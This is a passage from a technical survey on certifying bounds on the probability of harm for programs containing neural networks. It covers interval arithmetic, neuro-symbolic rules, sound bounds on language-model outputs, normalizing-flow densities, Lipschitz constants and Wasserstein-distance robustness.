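Suppose the program repeats the three-option choice until harm occurs or it has made a fixed number of choices. Each time, the logits may lie anywhere in the same ranges. The table gives hand-calculated bounds on the probability of harm.

| Choices | Separate intervals | Sum to one | Joint over logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 to 0.410 | 0.150 to 0.378 | 0.157 to 0.355 |
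| 2 | 0.205 to 0.824 | 0.278 to 0.613 | 0.289 to 0.584 |
| 3 | 0.237 to 1.243 | 0.387 to 0.759 | 0.401 to 0.732 |

By the third choice, separate intervals give an upper bound above 1. The total weight of all runs is always exactly 1, but after ten choices separate intervals would place it between 0.27 and 5.4. Interval Markov chains avoid this particular failure by requiring the probabilities out of each state to sum to one. The bounds in the joint column also widen, from 0.20 to 0.33, but this reflects real uncertainty about the logits.

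The relative error in the probability of one particular sequence compounds faster. If an analysis bounds each choice's probability to within 5% either way, the upper bound on the probability of a sequence of 100 choices is about 22,000 times the lower bound.

### Logical rules over network probabilities

Neuro-symbolic systems pass a network's probabilities to logical rules and compute the probability that the rules hold. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, bound this result when the input image may change slightly. In their driving example, one network estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules say that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and must do exactly one of braking and accelerating. Software compiles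 these rules into a formula:

```
P(rules hold) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) · (1 − P(red light)) · (1 − P(car))
```

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, the result is 0.724. If instead P(brake) lies between 0.6 and 0.9, P(red light) between 0.3 and 0.4, and P(car) between 0.1 and 0.2, plain interval arithmetic on the formula gives 0.648 to 1.152, because it allows braking to have probability 0.9 while accelerating has probability 0.4. The true range is 0.792 to 0.963.

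The formula is linear in each probability separately, so its minimum and maximum lie at corners of the ranges, but there can be exponentially many corners. Manginas and colleagues prove that finding the exact range is intractable in the worst case. They instead attach the compiled formula to the end of the network and run interval bound propagation through both as a single graph.

They tested this on systems that read several handwritten digits and compute the probability of each possible sum. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of the correct sum when each pixel may change by 0.001. For the last column, they kept the same intervals for the network but used a solver to find the exact range of the formula.

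| Digits | Intervals throughout | Exact range of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871 to 0.982 | 0.871 to 0.981 |
| 3 | 0.815 to 0.974 | 0.815 to 0.972 |
| 4 | 0.763 to 0.965 | 0.764 to 0.962 |
| 5 | 0.716 to 0.958 | 0.731 to 0.928 |

The width more than doubles between two digits and five, but up to four digits the rules add almost nothing to it. Most of the width comes from the ranges of the network's probabilities. The solver's extra precision also takes a lot of computing time. With pixel changes of 0.01 and five digits, the solver did not finish any example in 72 hours.

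On dashcam images with 230,400 input values, the interval method took about 0.09 seconds per image. With changes of 0.0001, it proved for 82.6% of test images that the rules stayed more likely than not to hold. This share fell to 6.2% with changes of 0.0005 and to zero with changes of 0.001. A program that draws its images from a wide distribution would need a very large number of boxes this small.

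### Language models

A language model writes text through a long sequence of softmax choices. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000, and the program draws one. If the prompt is fixed, the network has no uncertain input, so one run of the network (a forward pass) gives the next token's probabilities as plain numbers, and there are no intervals to propagate. The only difficulty is the number of possible texts.

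*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes sound bounds on the probability that a model's answer satisfies a rule. It works much like box splitting, with partial answers in place of boxes. The tool repeatedly takes the most probable undecided text. If the text is incomplete, the tool uses a forward pass to split it into all its one-token continuations. If it is complete, a checker decides whether it satisfies the rule. The undecided mass is the total probability of the texts still undecided.

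In a toy example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the rule forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight forward passes, the tool has found three acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.58 and one forbidden answer with probability 0.09. The probability of an acceptable answer therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The tool always expands the most probable text first. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method that expands one text per forward pass can resolve every text above a given probability, called the tolerance, in fewer passes.

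They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, each with 300 prompts designed to provoke violations. One task forbids leaking real email addresses in answers of up to 16 tokens, and the other two forbid insecure code and toxic text in answers of up to 32 tokens. For email addresses, the average gap was at most 0.043 after 15 to 26 passes. The other tasks were harder, as the results for the smallest model show.

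| Task | Tolerance | Average gap | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 |
| Insecure code | 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| Insecure code | 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 |
| Toxic text | 0.01 | 0.268 | 82 |
| Toxic text | 0.001 | 0.224 | 561 |
| Toxic text | 0.0001 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

Each tenfold reduction in tolerance takes five to seven times as many passes and narrows the gap by only 16 to 38%. If the trend for toxic text continued, a gap of 0.01 would require about a dozen more tenfold reductions. The number of parameters matters less. On toxic text, the 70-billion-parameter model had a gap of 0.215 at a tolerance of 0.001, slightly smaller than the smallest model's. The gap widens when probability is spread thinly over many answers, and longer answers make this worse.

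The bounds can show that a model is often unsafe, but they are much too wide to prove that a harm is rare. For the largest model, they put the average probability of a toxic answer to these prompts between 0.763 and 0.978. Wadhwa and colleagues compare their tool with a weak competitor, a sampler that adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it has drawn. With 6,126 forward passes, ordinary sampling could draw at least 190 answers to a prompt, enough for a 95% confidence interval at most about 0.14 wide. That width is close to the gap of 0.153 between the sound bounds, but a confidence interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability.

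The bounds become much tighter if the model samples more conservatively. With settings that sharpen the probabilities and discard unlikely tokens at each step, the smallest model's average gap fell to 0.011 for code and 0.036 for toxic text, after about 305 passes. These bounds apply only when the model uses those settings.

Two runs of the tool with identical settings classified between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts differently. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute this to small variations in the probabilities that the model's server returned. The bounds are therefore sound for the probabilities that the tool received, which may differ slightly between runs.

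Choosing the prompt at random turns the setup into a small generative program. The code task has 4,096 equally likely prompts, and the experiments used 300 of them. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that, for each model, at least 27% of the 4,096 prompts give a probability above 0.1 of writing insecure code. Averaging the bounds over all 4,096 prompts would remove the sampling error. At the reported average of 4.7 seconds per prompt, this would take a little over five hours per model.

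*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes sound lower bounds, but no upper bounds, on the probability of a harmful answer. These bounds can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. In the paper's tests, they were far below the upper limits from sampling.

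## Neural densities in conditioning statements

A neural network can also supply the likelihood in a conditioning statement. For example, a learned sensor model might give the density of a camera reading for each car position that the program draws. These densities weight the program's runs, and unlike the probabilities of a random choice, they need not add up to one. The analysis has to bound the total weight of all runs as well as the weight of the harmful ones.

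### Bounding a ratio

The quotient h/(h + s), which tightened the bounds for programs that discard runs, also works for weighted runs. Let H be the total weight of the harmful runs and S the total weight of all other runs. The posterior probability, which is the probability of harm given the observations, then satisfies

```
lower(H) / (lower(H) + upper(S))  ≤  P(harm)  ≤  upper(H) / (upper(H) + lower(S))
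```

If H lies between 0.01 and 0.02 and S between 0.05 and 0.20, the bounds on H/(H + S) are 0.01/0.21 ≈ 0.048 and 0.02/0.07 ≈ 0.286. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the more common version, which divides bounds on H by bounds on the total, H + S. The total lies between 0.06 and 0.22, so this version gives a looser interval, 0.045 to 0.333, because it ignores the correlation between H and the total.

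Only relative errors matter, because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the posterior unchanged. An error of 0.001 in H is harmless if the weights total 0.3, but if they total 0.0001, the error is ten times the total. Improbable observations make the total small, so they require a much more precise analysis.

To see the effect on the two-unit example, suppose that a sensor measures y with normally distributed noise, and the program conditions on the reading:

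```
x1 = sample uniform(-1, 1)
x2 = sample uniform(-1, 1)
y  = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)
observe 1.5 from normal(y, 0.5)
harmful if y > 1
```

The table gives hand-calculated bounds for several readings and noise levels, using 20 slices per draw and the exact range of y on each of the 400 boxes.

| Reading | Standard deviation of noise | Exact probability of harm | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.3125 | 0.300 to 0.325 |
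| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.763 | 0.668 to 0.845 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.487 | 0.065 to 0.930 |

A reading makes the weight vary inside almost every box, so the interval in the second row is seven times as wide as the one without a reading.

A more accurate sensor can make the probability of harm easier or harder to bound. If the reading is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, every safe run is at least five standard deviations from the reading. Its weight is therefore below four millionths of the maximum, so crude bounds are enough to show that harm is almost certain. If the reading is 1.0, harmful and safe runs near the threshold fit it about equally well. The boxes there typically span 0.2 in y, or two standard deviations, so the weight within a single box varies by a factor of about 7.4.

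### Errors in log-densities

Most programs condition on many observations. Their likelihoods multiply, so the errors in their log-likelihoods add. If an analysis bounds each of 20 log-densities to within 0.1, the total error can reach 2, and the bound on a run's weight can be off by a factor of e², or 7.4, in either direction. If H and S are equal, the true posterior is 0.5, but the bounds on it are then 0.018 and 0.982. Reducing each error to 0.01 narrows them to 0.40 and 0.60.

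An error that is the same in all runs would cancel out, but bounding H and S separately does not account for this.

Small errors in a network's output can become large errors in a log-density. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the network outputs a mean between 1 and 2, a reading of 1.5 is at most 0.5 from the mean. Over that range, the density varies by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.6, when the standard deviation is 0.5, and by a factor of e^12.5, about 268,000, when it is 0.1.

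Boxes whose outputs are far from the reading can stay large, because even their largest weight is tiny. Box splitting should therefore start with the box that has the largest gap between its upper and lower weight, instead of the most probable box. With an accurate sensor, the boxes that matter lie in a thin layer around the surface where the network's output equals the reading. To keep the weight nearly constant within a box, its sides must shrink in proportion to the standard deviation. With d draws, making the sensor ten times as accurate multiplies the number of boxes needed by about 10^(d−1), which is 10,000 for five draws.

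Adding up the log-densities before bounding them avoids some of the loss. Suppose that y lies between 1 and 2, and two sensors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, read 1 and 2. Leaving out constants, each log-density lies between −2 and 0, so adding the intervals gives −4 to 0, and the upper bound on the weight is about 55 times the lower bound. But y cannot be close to both readings at once, so the sum actually lies between −2 and −1, which reduces the ratio to about 2.7. A verifier can treat the network and the sum of the log-densities as one graph and exponentiate only at the end. The log-density of a normal distribution is a downward parabola in the mean, so tangents can bound it from above and chords from below.

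### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow can represent much more complicated densities than a normal distribution around a network's output. It is an invertible network F that turns a draw z from a simple base distribution into x = F(z). A program that only samples from a flow does not need the density, and the earlier methods apply with z as the draw. A conditioning statement needs the density at x, which the change-of-variables formula gives:

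```
log p(x) = log p_base(z) + log |det J|,    with z = F⁻¹(x)
```

J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the inverse F⁻¹ at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which F⁻¹ locally expands or shrinks volume. For example, if x = 2·z + 1, the flow spreads probability over twice the length, so the density at x is half the density at the corresponding z.

When x is fixed and the flow has no other inputs, the density is a single number. The density can vary, and so needs interval bounds, when x depends on the program's random draws or when the flow takes those draws as extra inputs. For example, a flow might model a sensor's readings given the car position that the program draws.

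For a general layer with D variables, computing the determinant takes on the order of D³ operations. *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (2015) therefore restricts flows to transformations with cheap determinants. The RealNVP architecture, which *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) uses to learn densities, does this with affine coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the variables unchanged and feeds it to two networks, s and t, which scale and shift the other part:

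```
x_a = z_a
x_b = z_b · exp(s(z_a)) + t(z_a)

inverse:       z_b = (x_b − t(x_a)) · exp(−s(x_a))
log |det J| =  −(s1(x_a) + s2(x_a) + ... )
```

The matrix J is triangular, because z_a does not depend on x_b and each entry of z_b depends on only one entry of x_b. Its determinant is therefore the product of the diagonal entries, which are 1 for the unchanged variables and exp(−s_i) for the others. The shifts do not appear in the determinant. Its logarithm is the negative sum of the outputs of s, which can be computed by adding one linear layer after the network, so ordinary bound propagation can handle it.

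Designers can also build a limit into the network. *NormFlowSDE* (2026) restricts the log-scales to the range from −α to α, so the log-determinant of a layer that transforms d variables lies between −α·d and α·d for any input. This bound is weak on its own, since with α = 1 and 20 variables it allows the density to vary by a factor of e^40.

The base density is harder to bound, because z_b is a product of two uncertain quantities. For example, a flow might have one variable and a standard normal base, with s and t depending on the program's draws. If, on some box, s lies between −0.1 and 0.1, t lies between 1 and 2, and the reading is 1.5, then z lies within 0.553 of zero. Ignoring a constant, bounding the two terms separately puts the log-density between −0.253 and 0.1. The true lower end is −0.202, because a larger s lowers the determinant term but also moves z closer to zero. With several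 layers, the loose range for z enters the next layer's networks, and the error grows.

### Flows that suit a verifier

In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) designed a flow that avoids these products. Its main component is the additive coupling layer, which drops the scaling and computes x_b = z_b + t(z_a). This layer's determinant is always 1, so it preserves volume. The design also allows scaling and other invertible affine maps with fixed weights, whose determinants are constant. A constant determinant multiplies the weight of every run equally and cancels out of the posterior.

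If t is a ReLU network, the inverse of the flow is piecewise affine. Abu Zaid and colleagues combine such a flow with a Laplace base distribution, whose log-density is a constant minus the sum of the absolute values of the components of z. Since |zᵢ| = ReLU(zᵢ) + ReLU(−zᵢ), the log-density of the whole flow is a ReLU network. Linear bound propagation, branch and bound, and enumeration of linear regions apply to it directly, and only the final exponential needs separate treatment. With a normal base distribution, the squares of the components of z need their own linear bounds.

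The density of a piecewise affine flow can still be hard to bound. Some flows use invertible linear layers followed by leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The Jacobian determinant of these flows depends on which units are on. If the slope is 0.1, each unit that the analysis leaves undecided widens the range of the density by a factor of 10. Linear bounds cannot remove this jump, so the verifier has to split on the unit.

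A constant determinant also makes the most probable outputs easy to describe. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove that the region of highest density with total probability q is the image, under the flow, of a ball around the origin of the base space. For a Laplace base, this ball contains every z whose coordinates have absolute values summing to at most some r. With two variables and q = 0.99, r is about 6.64. If a verifier proves that a classifier is safe on every output the flow produces from this ball, the probability of harm is at most 0.01.

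In their experiments, Abu Zaid and colleagues trained flows with three coupling layers on images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They then used two existing tools to try to prove that a classifier assigns the label 0 to every image that the flow for zeros produces from part of the densest 1% of its distribution. For classifiers with up to 15 layers, both tools finished within seconds. ERAN, which propagates zonotopes, was up to 70 times faster than Marabou, an exact solver. For a larger set of inputs, ERAN took 20 milliseconds, while Marabou reached its time limit of 200 seconds. These results show that existing tools can analyse a flow and a classifier together. But proving safety on less than 1% of the probability leaves more than 99% undecided, so the results don't give a useful bound on the probability of harm. The experiments also did not place the flow's density in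 a conditioning statement.

When there are many variables, the densest region includes extreme points. With 100 Laplace variables, the ball that holds 1% of the probability has a radius of about 78. It includes the point where one variable is 78 and the rest are zero, even though a single variable reaches 78 with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁴. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to return such extreme points as counterexamples, and that the resulting images often look nothing like the training data. They partly solved this problem by changing the distribution of the distance from the origin.

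The restrictions did not obviously harm the fit. The same architecture fitted four of five datasets better with the Laplace base than with a normal base, and changing the distance distribution improved the fit further on both image datasets. The experiments did not include flows with affine coupling, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost by giving up variable scaling. Abu Zaid and colleagues know of no theorem that flows of their kind can approximate every distribution.

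### Densities with no upper limit

The weights in these examples have an upper limit, but there may be no limit when a network predicts the variance of a normal distribution as well as its mean. If the mean equals the observation, the density is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation, so it grows without limit as the predicted variance approaches zero. A single set of runs with unlimited weight then makes the upper bound on the total weight infinite, as Beutner and colleagues found for interval traces.

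The effect on the posterior depends on whether the runs in the set are harmful. If they all are, only the upper bound on H is infinite, so the upper bound on the probability of harm is 1, but the lower bound is still useful. If they are all safe, the lower bound on the probability of harm is 0. If the set is undecided, the bounds are 0 and 1.

If the mean stays a minimum distance from the observation, the normal density there is bounded even if the variance can approach zero. At a fixed distance d between the mean and the observation, the density is largest when the standard deviation equals d, where it is about 0.242/d. If the mean stays at least 0.01 from the observation throughout a box, the density is at most about 24 on that box.

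An unbounded weight can still have a finite total. Suppose the mean always equals the observation and the predicted variance is x, a uniform draw between 0 and 1. The weight is then proportional to 1/√x, whose average is 2. Cutting the range of x into finitely many slices gives an infinite upper bound, because the weight is unbounded on the slice that touches 0. Slicing at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a lower bound of 1.71 and an upper bound of 2.41, but summing the infinite series requires a proof of how fast the variance shrinks. If the standard deviation were x, the weight would be proportional to 1/x, whose total is infinite, and the posterior would not exist.

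Training can push networks towards this problem. In *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Mattei and Frellsen (2018) study decoders, networks that turn a random code z into the mean and variance of a normal distribution over data. They prove that the likelihood of the training data has no upper limit, even for a very simple decoder. Their construction fixes the mean at one training example for every code. The variance is close to 1 for half of the codes and shrinks towards zero for the other half. The density at the chosen example then goes to infinity, while the first half of the codes keeps the density at the other examples from vanishing. The resulting model is useless because its only peak is at one training example, but training without extra constraints tends to move towards it.

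Mattei and Frellsen's remedy is to set a minimum variance, which can be done by adding a constant to every predicted variance. With a minimum of ξ and p output values, the density is at most (2πξ)^(−p/2). For ξ = 0.01, this bound is about 4 for one output value and about a million for ten, so it is often very loose. *NF-ULA* (2023) contains a similar result for flows with a normal base, whose density is bounded above if the scale functions are bounded. Discrete observations don't have this problem, because a probability is never more than 1.

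A loop can also make the total weight infinite even when every factor is finite. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a loop stops with probability one half on each pass and otherwise multiplies the weight by 3. Runs that multiply the weight n times before stopping contribute ½·(3/2)ⁿ, which grows with n, so the total is infinite. Their method and GuBPI both give bounds only for programs with a finite, positive total weight.

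For programs that apply a single bounded weight at the end, the method looks for a polynomial in the program's variables whose expected value after one more pass through the loop never exceeds its current value. Such a polynomial is an upper bound on the expected final weight from each state. Wang and colleagues report bounds comparable to or tighter than GuBPI's in as little as one fifteenth of the time, but caution that numerical errors in the solvers can make a result unsound. Zaiser and colleagues note that the method doesn't always find a bound, whereas GuBPI always returns one. The method's expressions allow only sums, differences and products, so each ReLU in a network would have to be written as an if-statement.

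### Likelihoods that are integrals

A decoder's likelihood for an observation o is itself an integral over the codes that could have produced it:

```
p(o) = ∫ p(o | z) · p(z) dz
```

If the two-unit network is the decoder, x1 and x2 are the code, and o is 1.5 with a noise of 0.5, the integral is about 0.280. The 400 boxes from the table bound it between 0.240 and 0.319, a factor of 1.32 apart. For 20 such observations, the factor would be about 270.

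A program can avoid the inner integral by drawing the code z and conditioning on p(o | z). This doesn't change the posterior, because the total weight already includes an integral over every draw. But each code variable becomes another dimension to split. A program with 20 observations, each with a two-variable code, and two other draws would have 42 dimensions.

If each observation has its own code, the integrals can be separated. For each box of the program's own draws, the analysis bounds 20 two-dimensional integrals and multiplies the results. The number of boxes then grows linearly with the number of observations instead of exponentially, but the relative errors still multiply.

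Statisticians usually replace the integral with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the average of log(p(o, z)/q(z)) over codes z drawn from an approximate distribution q. The ELBO never exceeds the true log-likelihood, but software normally estimates it by sampling, and the estimate can exceed the true log-likelihood. A sound lower bound requires a guaranteed way to compute the average.

Mattei and Frellsen add an upper bound on the likelihood. A decoder's distribution is a mixture of infinitely many simple distributions, so its likelihood on n data points cannot exceed that of the best mixture of such distributions. They prove that, if the outputs are Bernoulli or their variance has a lower limit, some mixture of at most n components achieves this maximum. Together with the ELBO, which is a lower bound, this gives an interval for the log-likelihood.

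This interval is less useful for a conditioning statement. The standard algorithm for fitting mixtures may stop at a suboptimal mixture, whose likelihood is not a valid upper bound. For a single observation, the best mixture is one normal distribution with the smallest allowed variance, centred on the observation, so the bound is the limit (2πξ)^(−p/2). This bound does not depend on the decoder's weights or inputs. If a program feeds its draws into the decoder, the bound is therefore the same for harmful and safe runs, and it cannot show that the observation favours one over the other.

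## Uncertain input distributions: Lipschitz constants and Wasserstein distance

The methods so far almost always assume that the program draws from the correct distribution. An analyst may not know how the real distribution P differs from the program's distribution Q, but may still be able to bound the size of the difference.

The Wasserstein distance W measures that size as the least average distance that probability has to move to turn Q into P. In the earlier case where x1 ranges up to 1.2 instead of 1, stretching the range moves each value by (x1 + 1)/10, which averages 0.1, so W is 0.1.

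### How far a network can stretch the distance

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The example network is steepest where both units are on, and there y = 2·x1, so L = 2.

The cheapest way of moving Q to P pairs each input x from Q with an input x′ from P, and the partners are W apart on average. If we run the network on both partners, their outputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs, so the outputs are at most L·W apart on average. This pairing is one way of moving one output distribution to the other, and the cheapest way cannot cost more:

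```
W(outputs under P, outputs under Q)  ≤  L · W(P, Q)
```

If a harm score has Lipschitz constant K, its average also changes by at most K·L·W. Suppose the damage in the example is max(0, y − 1), which has K = 1. Its average under the program is 7/48, or about 0.146. If W is at most 0.001, the real average lies between 0.144 and 0.148.

### Why a probability is harder

The probability of harm is the average of a score that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold t, and a jump has no Lipschitz constant. We can replace the jump with a ramp that rises in a straight line from 0 at t − h to 1 at t. The ramp has Lipschitz constant 1/h and is never below the jump, so for any h above 0

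```
P(f > t)  ≤  P-average of the ramp
          ≤  Q-average of the ramp + L·W/h
          ≤  Q(f > t − h) + L·W/h
```

A small h makes the last term large, and a large h counts many safe inputs as harmful. The table gives the example's upper bounds on the probability of harm, using the best h for each distance.

| Distance W | Using Q(f > t − h) | Using the average of the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.330 | 0.325 |
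| 0.001 | 0.368 | 0.351 |
| 0.01 | 0.489 | 0.437 |
| 0.1 | 0.890 | 0.720 |

At a distance of 0.001 and with h at about 0.07, the simpler formula adds about 0.055 to 0.3125. This amount grows roughly with the square root of the distance, so halving the amount requires dividing the distance by about four.

Moving the safe inputs nearest the boundary just across it gives the worst P within a distance of 0.001 and adds about 0.035 to the probability. This increase also grows with the square root of W, so a better proof could not remove the square root from the bound. The bounds look very loose when the real error is mild. For example, stretching the range of x1 to 1.2 gives a W of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.375, but the bound must also cover far worse distributions at that distance.

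Even a small W can make the bound too loose for rare harms. If the threshold in the example were 3, harm would be impossible under the program, because y never exceeds 2. With h = 1 and W = 0.001, the bound on the real probability of harm is 0.002. A real distribution can come very close to this bound if 0.2% of its probability lies just above x1 = 1.5 instead of near x1 = 1. Certifying a probability of one in a million here would require knowing that W is at most 0.0000005.

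In the car program, the two branches differ by 0.19 in their probability of harm, so an error of 0.039 in the label's probability adds only 0.007 to the error in the overall probability of harm. Conditioning usually makes the result more sensitive to errors in the input distribution. Suppose the program observes 1.5 from a sensor with a standard deviation of 0.5, and we scale the weights so that the largest possible is 1. The weight changes by at most 1.21 per unit of y, so with W = 0.001 the total weight, about 0.351, moves by at most 0.0024, or 0.7%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the total weight is only 0.078 and moves by at most 0.012, or 15%.

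### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Computing L exactly is NP-hard (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*), but a sound analysis needs only an upper bound on L. The quickest bound to compute is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. This bound is valid because a ReLU never increases distances. In the two-unit example, both matrices stretch vectors by at most √2, so the product is exactly 2. In the earlier network with two hidden layers, the product is 5.02 × 4.70 × 2.24, or 52.8, while the steepest of its five linear regions has a slope of only 30.4.

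The product is loose because consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most. In y = ReLU(10·x1) + 10·ReLU(x2), for example, the first layer multiplies x1 by 10 and the second layer multiplies ReLU(x2) by 10, so the product is about 100. But neither input passes through both large weights, and the true constant is √200, or about 14.1.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called LipSDP that avoids much of this loss. When the input z of a ReLU changes by Δz, its output h changes by some Δh between 0 and Δz, so Δh·(Δz − Δh) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for weights λi of zero or more, one per unit, such that

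```
(Δy)² + 2·[λ1·Δh1·(Δz1 − Δh1) + λ2·Δh2·(Δz2 − Δh2) + ...]  ≤  L²·|Δx|²
```

holds for all values of Δx and Δh. The bracket is never negative for the real network, so Δy is at most L·|Δx|. Finding the smallest such L is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation that standard solvers handle reliably. In the example with the large weights, λ1 = 2 and λ2 = 200 prove L = √200, the exact value.

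The version with one weight per unit, LipSDP-Neuron, gives a sound bound in exact arithmetic. The most precise version in the paper, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints on pairs of units and isn't sound, because it assumes that the difference between two units' changes follows the same rule as a single unit. But if the inputs of two ReLUs both rise by 1, one may be on and the other off, so their outputs change by different amounts. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1, the published theorem would certify any constant above 0, however small. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that others had reported counterexamples to LipSDP-Network, and uses one weight per unit to avoid them.

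Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods on handwritten-digit classifiers with five hidden layers. The method took 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes on one with 3,000 units. For a network with 500 layers of 100 units, they bounded groups of five layers and multiplied the results, which also took about 12 minutes. Multiplying the group bounds brings back some of the looseness of the simple product.

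Later work has mostly made this calculation faster. Xue and colleagues split the large constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes two faster methods. ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and ECLipsE-Fast is quicker still but typically looser. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the simple product. For a very large network, a loose constant is therefore often the only one available, unless the network's designers used layers with a known constant.

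A local constant, which holds only within a given region, can be much smaller. In the network with two hidden layers, the slope is 30.4 in one linear region and 5 in another. Bound propagation shows which units stay on or off throughout a box, so their slopes there are 1 or 0. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses such limits on each unit's slope in a semidefinite program to compute strict upper bounds that approach the network's exact slope as the region shrinks. The advantage disappears on large regions because bound propagation becomes uninformative there, as *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) explains.

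A local Lipschitz constant holds only within a region, and when the input distribution is uncertain, the real distribution may put probability outside that region. A sound analysis therefore needs either a limit on the possible inputs or a constant that holds everywhere.

The Lipschitz constant must also cover the arithmetic around the network. In the program that steers a car by s = x1 − y/2, adding the separate constants for x1 and y/2 gives 1 + 2/2 = 2, but the true constant is 1 because the network's correction partly cancels the change in x1. Analyzing the program and the network as one graph can account for this cancellation, as it did for the bounds on s.

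### The worst distribution within a given distance

One can also look for the worst distribution directly. For any harm score ℓ and any price c of zero or more,

```
P-average of ℓ  ≤  c·W + Q-average of [ max over x′ of ( ℓ(x′) − c·|x′ − x| ) ]
```

The proof again uses the pairing with the smallest average distance. For each pair, ℓ(x′) is at most c·|x′ − x| plus the maximum in the brackets, and averaging over the pairs gives the result. The penalty c grows with the distance an input moves, so a distant harmful point has little effect on the bound. In the example with W = 0.001, setting c to about 17 gives the exact worst case, an increase of 0.035.

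Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi applied this approach to neural networks in 2018, to train them to perform well on every distribution near the data. If the score is smooth enough and the penalty for moving the input is large enough, gradient ascent reliably finds the inner maximum. For a ReLU network, it may stop at a local maximum below the true one, and the result is then too small to be a sound bound. Branch and bound could give a sound upper bound on the maximum, but it would have to search around each input or box.

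Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use the slope of the classifier's loss to estimate the effect of small shifts in the input distribution. These first-order estimates take little compute, but they are accurate only as the Wasserstein distance approaches zero, so they don't give a sound bound at a fixed distance. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) continues this work with a training method. The trained network may tolerate shifts better, but a separate analysis still has to certify it.

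All these methods need a value for W. If it is estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026), which concerns networks that approximate posterior distributions, adapts a statistical guarantee from Fournier and Guillin. If extreme values are rare enough, the distribution of the samples lies within some Wasserstein distance ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For n samples and d > 2 inputs, the distance typically shrinks like n^(−1/d), so with five inputs, reducing it tenfold takes about 100,000 times as much data.

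### Replacing a distribution with points or normal mixtures

Wasserstein distance can also measure error that the analysis introduces. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, divide the inputs into cells and replace the distribution in each cell with a single point that carries the cell's probability. The function can be evaluated exactly at finitely many points, so the only error comes from replacing the original distribution with those points. The resulting error in the output is at most the Wasserstein distance between the original distribution and the points, multiplied by the function's Lipschitz constant.

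They mostly use the 2-Wasserstein distance W2, which takes the square root of the average squared distance and is never smaller than W. If W2 is the proved error in the output, Chebyshev's inequality gives

```
P(f > t)  ≤  (probability of points with f > t − h) + (W2/h)²
```

The global constant L often overstates how much a function stretches distances. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has L = 0.25, but its chords from x = 5 have a slope of at most 0.13. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore use linear bound propagation to compute a separate limit for each point. They can also include a constant term in the bound, which helps when the function is bounded. On a three-dimensional network layer, this lowered the proven error bound after one step from 0.202 to 0.121, still about ten times the error of 0.012 estimated by simulation.

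The number of points needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a simple bounded function and 1,000 well-placed points, the proved error was 0.0087 in one dimension and 0.21 in four. To keep the (W2/h)² term at 0.01, we would have to lower the threshold by 0.087 and 2.1, respectively. These bounds are sound for a known input distribution, and for an uncertain one if its assumed distance from the nominal distribution is correct.

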